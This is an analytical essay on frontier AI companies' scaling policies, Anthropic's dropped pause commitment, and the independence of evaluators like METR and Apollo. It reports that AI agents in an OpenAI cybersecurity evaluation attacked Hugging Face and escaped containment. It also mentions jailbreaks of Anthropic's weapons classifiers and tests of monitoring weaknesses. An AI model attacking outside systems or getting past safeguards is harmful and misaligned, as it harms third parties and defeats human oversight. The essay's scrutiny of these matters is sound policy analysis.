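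### Did the evaluators' help make the policies weaker?

Advisers who want a company to adopt a policy have a reason to settle for one it will accept. Christiano, for example, accepted a higher ASL-3 threshold than he would have chosen. If such compromises weakened the policies, those written with an evaluator's documented help should be looser than the others.

The first versions do not show this pattern. Anthropic, which had the most help, adopted more frequent tests than Google DeepMind, stated more clearly when it would pause, and wrote a narrower escape clause than its advisers had proposed. There is no evidence that OpenAI had direct help with drafting, but its policy was stricter than Anthropic's on the frequency of tests and on outside audits. G42's later policy, written with help from METR and SaferAI, has all nine of METR's common elements, but this count doesn't measure how strict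 each element is.

The sample is very small, and the comparison is imperfect. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, and Google DeepMind cited its work, so neither company wrote its policy in isolation. Anthropic's leaders already worried about catastrophic risk, so they might have written a demanding policy without help, or might have asked for help because they wanted one.

The order of Anthropic's revisions is a little more informative. Version 2.0 still credited METR with introducing the framework, but it no longer thanked METR by name for advice, only "many external groups". It also removed or demoted much of what can be traced to ARC Evals, including the replication threshold and the detailed method for drawing out a model's abilities. The strictest and most precise provisions date from the period of closest documented cooperation, and the loosening came later. However, Anthropic may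 have kept consulting METR privately. By then it had also learned how hard its rules were to follow and faced stronger competitors, and either could explain the changes.

The comparison leaves out the policy that a less accommodating adviser might have obtained. ARC Evals could have refused to be publicly associated with the policy unless it included an outside auditor or a lower threshold, and Anthropic might have agreed. Anthropic might also have published a weaker policy without ARC Evals' advice, or no policy that year.

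## What did the policies make companies do, and why was the pause commitment dropped?

Anthropic's policy first required the company to do something expensive in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Since version 2.0, the policy had required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. This was the case with Opus 4, although Anthropic had not shown that the model could help someone build a weapon.

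The evidence has stayed inconclusive. When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It therefore could not make a strong case that the models were safe, though the results were not strong evidence of danger either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

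To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that block material about making weapons in users' messages and Claude's answers. It also strengthened security around its model weights.

### What ASL-3 changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the fullest inside account. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption. He led the rewrite and so has an interest in showing that the old version had faults, which makes his praise for that version easier to accept than his complaints about it.

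Karnofsky believes Anthropic made Claude more resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions than it would have without a policy like this one. Researchers prioritized a method called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer had grounds to insist that the work get done because the company had publicly declared the goal.

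Having to explain decisions in writing also helped. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why it thought it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later considered loosening a classifier, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He is still unsure whether the result justified the effort.

Habryka doubted that the result was worth much. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, he guessed that jailbreaking any model for a particular question would take about ten hours, far less time than it takes to build a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that his example was a recipe for sarin, a nerve agent, while the ASL-3 protections of the time covered only biological weapons. The group that had found the sarin jailbreak confirmed this. It added that it had later bypassed the biological filters too, with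 a general method that took roughly 40 person-hours, and that the flaw was fixed after the group reported it. Another commenter noted that someone who needs many attempts to find a jailbreak is easier to catch through monitoring.

These figures are rough and come from a forum discussion. If they are about right, the classifiers substantially hinder the poorly resourced amateurs ASL-3 was meant to stop, but would only slightly hinder an organized group with skilled people. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei named aggressive filtering of biology questions in October 2026 as one of the company's costly choices.

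The effect on security was mixed. Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic build up its security capacity faster, which he considers good. Much of the effort went into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how quickly data can leave the company's systems, so that stealing a file as large as a model's weights would take a long time. He calls these controls a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

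Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought ASL-3 security had to stop sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders, and Anthropic wrote this reading into its policy eight days before it activated ASL-3. Karnofsky says the company would probably have met that weaker requirement even without the bandwidth controls, the most prominent new measure. If he is right, the final requirement did not make the controls necessary, though staff may have built them because they expected a stricter one.

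### The pressure to stay below the next threshold

Karnofsky thinks the thresholds beyond ASL-3 did harm. People at Anthropic generally understood that crossing the thresholds for state weapons programs and automated research would require security good enough to keep out state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down enough to have a similar effect.

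ASL-3 gave staff a target they could reach. For ASL-4, they could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The people assessing a model knew that finding it had crossed the threshold could do the company extreme damage. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

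The man giving this account wanted the rule changed, and the pressure is one of his main arguments for changing it. Outsiders can't check his assurance that the pressure never affected a result. But he had little to gain from admitting that commercial considerations weighed on Anthropic's safety judgments. Any company that tests its own models and has a lot to lose from an unwelcome finding would face the same pressure.

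Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by giving the judgment to someone who would not bear the consequences, such as an outside evaluator, or by making the consequences of an unwelcome finding less severe. Version 3.0 mostly took the second approach, though it also introduced outside review of Risk Reports under limited conditions.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, no longer contained the promise to pause. Two researchers at GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, compared the old and new texts in detail. They point out that Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had. What it loosened were its promises about more capable models:

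- Security meant to keep out state-level attackers became a recommendation for the industry. It had been Anthropic's own ASL-4 requirement.
- Anthropic now sets safeguards only for the next level of capability. It used to set them for two levels ahead, which it now considers too rigid.
- It dropped the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and with it a promise to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.
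- It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of threats without giving a reason, and added sabotage by AI models.

Karnofsky explains that the old policy did three jobs at once, and the new version splits them up. The industry recommendations now cover what would make AI safe worldwide, Risk Reports provide a framework for assessing risk in public, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap pushes Anthropic's own staff to build safeguards.

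Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and the internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risks. They also explain why the company decided to go ahead, which Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer does in a structured way. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost.

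The Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". They include "moonshot" research projects on security and proposals for laws that become stricter as risks grow. Karnofsky concedes that missing a goal has milder consequences than having to stop training, but he expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough motivation. He thinks people work harder toward a goal they can reach, like a runner who finishes faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

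One early result fits his theory. According to its Roadmap archive, Anthropic met its goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with its recent bug bounties. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found that its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them, and its uncertainty gave others little reason to slow down. US politicians had also shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. In addition, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged the strictest of its own security levels "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably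 require help from national security agencies.

The company considered defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. It also argued in the new policy that if it alone stopped, it would lose the ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone in that zone would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks a call for everyone to slow down is more credible when it comes from a front-runner.

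Karnofsky's explanation of the timing differs slightly from the company's. Anthropic's announcement gave weight to the political climate, while he says the rewrite was not a reaction to recently learning that strong regulation was unlikely. He had been pushing for it since February 2025 and describes it as correcting design flaws. He notes that people inside the company give different accounts of what changed because they had different ideas of what the policy was for. Both explanations can be true, since a policy that assumed governments would be willing to regulate may look badly designed when they aren't.

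GovAI's researchers accept that competition makes unilateral restraint difficult, but they point out that by this reasoning Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have prompted others to act. No leading developer had tried a pause, so nobody can say who is right.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then but has not restored the pause commitment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules on redaction and review.

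Karnofsky predicted that being honest about risk would be easier once an honest answer no longer triggered drastic consequences. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met its research-pace threshold. Under the old policy, the same finding could have required protection against theft by states before further training. The declaration is some evidence for his prediction, but it came in a stock-market filing, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An earlier version of the filing had warned that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and a revision in early November added that this had already occurred. Even if Anthropic had left the old commitment in its policy, it would have been hard to keep, because it depended on noticing the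 threshold in time.

### How binding had the promise been?

Williams and Freund concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it. If Anthropic had kept it, it would have had to either pause and fall behind its competitors or use the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little danger. The researchers were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expected some other companies to use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding similar transparency.

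Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, spoke of "triage mode". Triage means deciding which patients to treat first when there are too many, so the phrase suggests that the company can't deal with every danger at once. It is a resigned description from an organization that helped design the original policy.

Others had taken the old policy as a promise to stop. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that under that policy, if Anthropic's tools became too powerful for it to control, "they would stop building them".

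Anthropic could always amend the policy with its board's approval, and every version had some form of escape clause. Karnofsky says the company always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes the policy after October 2024 better than the first version, whose escape clause covered only extreme emergencies.

Anthropic's staff had also described the policy as firmer than its text. Habryka writes that on more than a dozen occasions employees told him the RSP bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast to keep him from giving in to the Sirens. Some contrasted it with vaguer statements about not pushing AI capabilities forward, and told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He also recalls employees saying the company was on track to keep out state-backed hackers and would pause if it failed. He told them this level of security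 was unachievable, and many replied that he lacked the expertise to judge.

Habryka quoted an exchange with Hubinger as an example. Hubinger replied that he had been responding to someone who said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He argued that the text did make that clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question.

Habryka compared this to a website whose owner promises in its privacy policy never to share users' private messages. A worried user asks whether the site will keep them private, and the owner points to the policy. A week later the owner changes the policy and shares the messages. The owner had described the policy accurately, but the user had asked what the site would do.

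Hubinger's distinction is accurate but doesn't address whether Anthropic would stop, which is what outsiders wanted to know. Habryka is a longstanding critic, and most of the conversations he reports were private. Still, Karnofsky accepts that the company gave a misleading impression, and GovAI's researchers say Anthropic failed to correct it. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the complaint, saying Karnofsky had been clear and consistent about the policy's limits.

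The impression may have affected decisions elsewhere. Habryka says that people who wanted America to stay ahead of China in AI told him they were counting on developers to protect their models from theft, and cited Anthropic's commitment as a reason to think developers could. If the commitment was never realistic, these people were relying on security that nobody was going to build.

### The dispute over the strategy

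Habryka thought the rewrite discredited the strategy of asking companies and governments for conditional promises. Around 2023, he wrote, people worried about AI had to choose between that strategy and asking governments to slow development directly. He estimated that about 60 percent of the field's talent and money went into conditional promises, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, whose tests were supposed to show when a condition had been met. He concluded that "if-then commitments are dead" because he saw no test clear enough to trigger a promise and no company willing to be bound by one.

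The direct measures he had in mind included legal liability for harms caused by AI, limits on building data centers, and taxes on the chips used to train models. He thought these had attracted more political support than rules that depend on capability tests.

Karnofsky replied that political support for any slowdown had been much weaker than he had hoped, and that this was an even bigger setback for people who wanted an immediate pause. He thought testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behaved and had made new policies possible. He also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original RSP implied, because it would have kept researchers from learning from more capable models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk. Habryka answered that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. He wanted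 rules that would slow progress gradually and make stronger measures easier later.

Replying for METR, Barnes said it aims to keep the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. It tries to do this by assessing as well as it can how dangerous current and coming systems are, and by being independent and trustworthy enough for its advice to be weighed against the companies'. If political will grew, METR could help direct it. She thought this had been METR's approach throughout. Her description did not mention conditional commitments, though she would not be surprised to find that she had once emphasized them more. Another commenter said METR and Apollo had moved away at least a year earlier from the strategy Habryka criticized.

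Barnes also denied that METR had taken many people away from other safety work, saying that only two or three of its employees had been doing full-time technical AI safety research when they joined. A commenter listed more than a dozen staff with earlier ties to the field. Barnes answered that most of them had been students or grantmakers or had held non-technical jobs, and that Anthropic had hired far more experienced safety researchers.

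Habryka overstated his case when he wrote that no company had signed on to if-then commitments, since six companies' policies contained them in December 2025. His 60 percent figure is a personal guess, and Karnofsky thinks most AI safety staff worked on neither evaluations nor conditional commitments.

Habryka has the stronger case on regulation. Karnofsky himself says that lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, they find it much easier to require what companies already do. That undercuts the 2023 plan for governments to strengthen voluntary promises, and it means that when a company withdraws a promise, lawmakers also lose a precedent. Hubinger similarly wrote in the same discussion that version 3.0 relied on transparency because strong regulation now seemed extremely unlikely.

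That does not show that Habryka's alternative would have worked. The direct measures he prefers had not become law either, so they have no better record than conditional promises.

By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for something closer to direct regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. According to Mathur, the law would let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. A month earlier, thezvi had discussed AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. Calvin argued that the bill would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Whether the company's lobbying follows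 the essay or the draft bill will matter more than the essay itself.

### Did any policy stop a company?

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down by a significant amount because of a policy like this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put that to the test within six months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt development at the "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The order of events matters:

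- July 11–13, 2026: AI agents running in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI works out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
- August 7: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that the unreleased Astra has reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It pauses internal work on the model that does not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reports in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
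- August 18: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training. Its largest planned training run stays on hold until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
- September 1–3: OpenAI names Astra its first model at the critical cyber level and begins releasing it. Only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities, as Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

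The case for the policy is that OpenAI had defined the critical level in April 2025, more than a year before the attack. It acted when it could no longer rule out that level, without waiting for proof, and applied stricter controls to its internal work. A company with no written policy could have treated Astra as an ordinary product until someone misused it.

The incident is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI raised the alarm less than three weeks after it traced the attack to its own agents. The attack had shown that the agents could break into a real company and that OpenAI's containment did not hold. Such an embarrassment would lead almost any company to tighten its controls, with or without a framework. Both causes may also have worked together, with the attack making the critical level hard to rule out and the policy determining what OpenAI had to do about it.

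Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the clearer example of a policy working on its own, because no security incident forced it, but Anthropic had its safeguards ready and did not have to stop work. OpenAI stopped some of its work, but only after an incident. Nobody has yet documented a company holding back a frontier model for months solely because its policy required it.

Karnofsky's claim therefore holds, but mostly because of the words "by a significant amount". OpenAI's restrictions lasted weeks, and it then released the model. Its policy also let OpenAI decide which safeguards were adequate and when it had them.

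It is harder to tell whether the policy caused Anthropic's delay in the autumn. Three weeks after it declared its research threshold met, the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had raised the safety and security standards for training the model, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The policy's promise to delay probably did not require the postponement, because Anthropic did not appear to have a clear lead. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in such a close race.

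Anthropic had by then gone public, and was worth $1.75 trillion on November 19, its first day of trading. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, noted that shareholders would press it for profits. That morning Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems were safe and under human control. In his essay he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

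These statements come close to the commitment Anthropic had deleted nine months earlier. They have no threshold, no test and no procedure for changing them, so outsiders would find it even harder to tell when the company broke them. Yet Anthropic announced the six-week delay eleven days after the speech, and it had announced no pause in the two and a half years when its written policy included a commitment to pause.

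## How independent are the evaluators of the companies they advise?

When a company's promises aren't tied to a threshold or test, the public has to rely more on outside evaluators who can see its models and records. METR has had such access at four companies, and it helped shape the policy of one of them. A company could influence an evaluator by paying it or by controlling what it sees. Staff on the two sides may be friends, former colleagues or future employers. An evaluator may also go easy on work it helped produce. METR has protected itself fairly well against the influence of company money, but it depends much more on access, which companies can refuse.

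### Money

METR's *Why donate?* argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps the group's evaluations trustworthy. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED, helped raise about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the group's share at about $17 million. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months for work that includes assessing risks, testing monitoring systems and investigating incidents. With this outside funding, METR can still pay its staff if it loses a company's goodwill.

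METR refuses company money and also donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic wants a reviewer with no connections that could create a conflict of interest or look like one, and that owning no Anthropic shares is not enough. He noted that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. A nonprofit hoping for their donations has a reason not to upset them.

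Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic did not yet require outside review of most of its reports, so the shortage of impartial reviewers also served as an excuse. But the shortage is real, and it has probably grown since he wrote in February 2026. Anthropic's stock market listing in November will make it easier for employees to sell shares and give the proceeds away.

METR's rule stops the direct gifts, but as worded it does not cover former employees or investors. It is also unclear how the rule applies to pooled funds, whose managers decide where to send other people's donations. METR takes money from several such funds, and a frontier company's employee could give to one whose managers then decide to fund METR.

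Some of METR's support is indirectly linked to an Anthropic investor. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and an investor in Anthropic gains if reviewers find its models safe. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, so his interests do not all favor lenient reviews. METR's list of supporters does not include amounts. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect.

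According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given it free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use of their models. METR calls the quantity "significant" and gives no figure. The tokens it spends on testing a company's model resemble the records a client gives its auditor. But METR also uses free tokens for research and everyday engineering, which saves it money, as a donation would. It could probably now afford to pay for the tokens it uses in that work, and doing so would remove the doubt about its independence at little cost.

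### Access and secrecy

METR cannot buy access to a company's unreleased models, and in 2023 it had very little say over the terms of access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post meant to correct the impression that METR was an auditor, describes its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect release decisions, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI also wrote that nobody could reliably judge GPT-4's more dangerous abilities without further tests.

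In 2023, ARC Evals advised Anthropic on its commitments but had no independent standing to report whether the company kept them, which limited what the public could learn from its involvement.

Anthropic and METR later disagreed about why stronger audits had not followed. An Anthropic employee wrote on a forum that he knew of no third party able to do a strong audit, and cited METR's disclaimer. Someone from METR replied that the group could not promise thorough tests of every leading company at short notice, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Companies could, for example, let a METR employee observe their work or send METR a draft policy for comment, which would take much less labor than a full evaluation. The commenter also worried about "safety-wash", meaning that people might assume METR was overseeing all the companies and would speak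 up if something alarming happened. Each side had a reason to blame the other, but METR's point is easier to check, because companies have since granted more access and METR has used it.

Some later agreements still required METR to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. That changed in early 2026 with a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and answered METR's questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could reveal. METR wrote the public report itself, and no company had the right to approve it. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

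METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any participating company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, or why. If companies are more likely to leave when the findings are bad, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

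The companies could also redact or anonymize their own information. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgment was subjective. It reported no such redactions beyond those noted in the text, but it did have to leave out some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR also wrote that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, although these would have been useful to the public and regulators. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but METR described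 doing so only for unflattering ones. If it was less strict with flattering claims, the report is slightly biased in the companies' favor.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its candor is a safeguard because readers can allow for a bias they know about. A reader commented beneath the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was largely true in early 2026, because no company had to take part. It is a little less true of Anthropic now, because the company's policy requires outside review in some circumstances, but Anthropic can look for an acceptable reviewer other than METR.

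METR relies on developers' cooperation for most of its model evaluations. It labels twelve of the fifteen reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* as partnerships with the developer. The three it produced without company involvement all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can test a model once it is on the market, and METR occasionally does, but a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before outsiders can test it.

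On the same page, METR lists what it thinks every developer should let it study: the company's internal incidents, whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behavior, whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Publishing these terms in advance should help METR resist pressure in private negotiations, because outsiders can compare what it asked for with what it got.

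METR's access also makes it responsible for rival companies' secrets, and a leak could end its access to all of them. Outside experts advise METR on security, and it runs tests and audits at least once a year, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they had not reached sensitive information in either case.

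### Personal ties

Barnes, METR's founder, was a researcher at OpenAI until 2022. Chris Painter, now METR's president, did part-time contract work with her there in 2019 on a method for having AI systems debate each other. METR has since evaluated OpenAI's models many times. Barnes and Painter's work at OpenAI was years ago, and it may have helped METR understand how such companies work.

Christiano's position in 2023 was more awkward. On September 19, the day Anthropic's first policy took effect, the company named him one of the five initial members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He was a main designer of the framework, and the trust oversaw its first use. He also ran the Alignment Research Center, which still housed ARC Evals, whose evaluators were advising Anthropic and had tested one of its models.

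Anthropic disclosed Christiano's appointment as a trustee, and trustees have no financial stake in the company, so he could not profit from a lenient policy. The arrangement was also brief. ARC Evals became a separate organization in December 2023, and Christiano left the trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Another trustee, Jason Matheny, ran RAND, whose researchers had advised Anthropic on security. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

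Karnofsky had ties to both the evaluators and Anthropic. In 2022 he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center that year, by one forum user's count. His wife was already president of Anthropic, whose models the center's evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested a few months later. Karnofsky later helped design the safety policies, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time. He had disclosed the marriage in his 2023 essay, so readers can allow for it when they weigh what he wrote about the policies, but the disclosure does not help them judge whether his position made ARC Evals more accommodating toward Anthropic.

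These ties came up in a 2024 exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A year earlier, Anthropic had promised to let an "independent, external organization" evaluate its models. A reader asked whether METR was that organization, and pointed to the Open Philanthropy grants and Karnofsky's marriage. Habryka replied that he would not call METR independent and that it did not meet Anthropic's promise, but that he saw no organization better placed to evaluate the models.

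Barnes describes the goal more modestly, as an independent and "minimally-conflicted" body of experts, which allows for some conflicts. She and Habryka therefore disagree more about the label than about the facts. Anyone with the skills to evaluate frontier models has probably worked at one of the companies or has friends there.

Nobody has shown that friendship or family ties changed a METR finding, and METR's 2026 reviews disagreed with Anthropic on some important points. There is better evidence of pressure through access, because METR has described it. That pressure applied to everyone in the 2026 pilot, including Google and Meta, where METR's leaders have no comparable history.

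Evaluators' prospective jobs may affect their independence more than their past ones, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to keep its managers happy. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, which makes leaving less tempting, but a nonprofit can't match the value of shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. US law addresses a similar problem in accounting by barring a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

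### The self-review threat

The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats to an auditor's judgment: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Donations and job offers create self-interest, and friendships create familiarity. A company that can cut off access may intimidate an evaluator without making a threat. Self-review arises when auditors evaluate their own earlier work or that of colleagues at the same firm.

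Suppose an accounting firm designs the software that a client uses to record its sales, and then audits the client's accounts. The auditors have to check whether the software records sales correctly. If they find a fault, they have to tell the client that their own firm made a mistake, and the firm may be liable for the damage. They may also fail to look, because they already believe the software works. Even honest auditors can fail to look for this reason, so a rule against dishonesty would not prevent it.

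In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded to the collapse in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars accounting firms from providing certain services to listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, management functions, and designing or installing financial information systems. The international ethics code for accountants now also bars firms from giving listed companies and similar audit clients any other service that might lead the firm to check its own work in the audit. It makes an exception for advice on matters that come up during the audit, as long as the auditor does not take over management's decisions.

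These rules do not apply to METR, and most of its 2023 advice would probably not disqualify it even if they did. The American ban covers services provided during the audit, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and removed much of what came from ARC Evals. METR's reviews also mostly assess whether Anthropic's claims about risk are true, and do not judge the quality of the 2023 policy.

METR now reviews companies' risk claims and also advises developers on their safety policies, according to *Featured Research*. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists risk assessment as one of three main lines of work, and advising on company policies among the projects METR would continue when opportunities arose. If METR helped a company choose a capability threshold and later judged whether the company had crossed it, the self-review threat would be similar to the one in the software example.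 METR would have a reason to defend the threshold as sensible and measurable, even if the reviewers were trying to be fair.

METR's tests of companies' monitoring systems create a milder version of the problem. In a test in March 2026, METR attacked Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses. In October, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's Risk Report on models misbehaving in high-stakes settings, where good monitoring is one of the main protections. If Anthropic fixed the weaknesses as METR suggested, METR may have been inclined to trust the fixes. The accountants' code would probably allow this, because the advice grew out of testing and Anthropic decided what to do with it. Auditors would also be much less useful if they could never recommend fixes.

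METR also has a reputation at stake in the approach as a whole. It tells job applicants that it helped propose frontier safety policies, which most major AI developers have now adopted. Claiming that credit leaves it badly placed to judge whether the policies have worked. METR has usually avoided that judgment by comparing the policies without grading them, and since October 2023 it has told readers that voluntary commitments are not enough. Its leaders have not been noticeably protective of the policies either, as in Painter's remark about "triage mode."

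SaferAI is a clearer case of self-review than METR, although it is usually described as an outside critic. It helped write G42's safety framework, and its researchers later graded that framework along with eleven others. They gave every company low scores, so they do not appear to have been lenient, but SaferAI should not be the only source for judging G42's framework.

If organizations had been completely banned from both advising and evaluating the same company in 2023, a company advised by ARC Evals would have had trouble finding an equally capable evaluator, because ARC Evals had unusually detailed knowledge of how to test for autonomous replication. Accounting can separate the two roles because it has several large firms with trained staff, agreed standards and a regulator that inspects them. AI evaluation has few organizations and hardly any settled standards.

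The field has grown since then, so companies could now adopt the simplest part of the accountants' solution by taking advice on their thresholds from one organization and asking another to review how they apply them. Where that is impossible, METR could wait a fixed period after advising a company before reviewing it, or at least assign different people to advise and review. These measures would not reduce METR's dependence on access, and METR would lose some influence over policies.

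### Paid evaluators and government institutes

Apollo Research has made the opposite choice about fees. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group explains that it generally asks the parties for whom it works to pay a fair market price. It wants evaluation to grow into a functioning industry, modeled on larger and older ones, and thinks evaluators should be paid for their work until the field is mature enough for other arrangements. Its internal rules are meant to keep the fees from influencing the results:

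- Apollo does not accept work if its pay depends on the outcome.
- It takes no grants or investments, outside its contracts, from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.
- It does not accept work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research.

Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit. Even when a fee does not depend on the result, future fees can depend on keeping the client. If a listed client supplies more than 15 percent of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, the accountants' code treats this as a threat to the firm's independence and requires extra safeguards. After five years above that level, the firm normally has to give up the audit. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that relies on their fees could easily get more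 than 15 percent of its income from one of them. Apollo's published norms do not limit how much of its income may come from one company.

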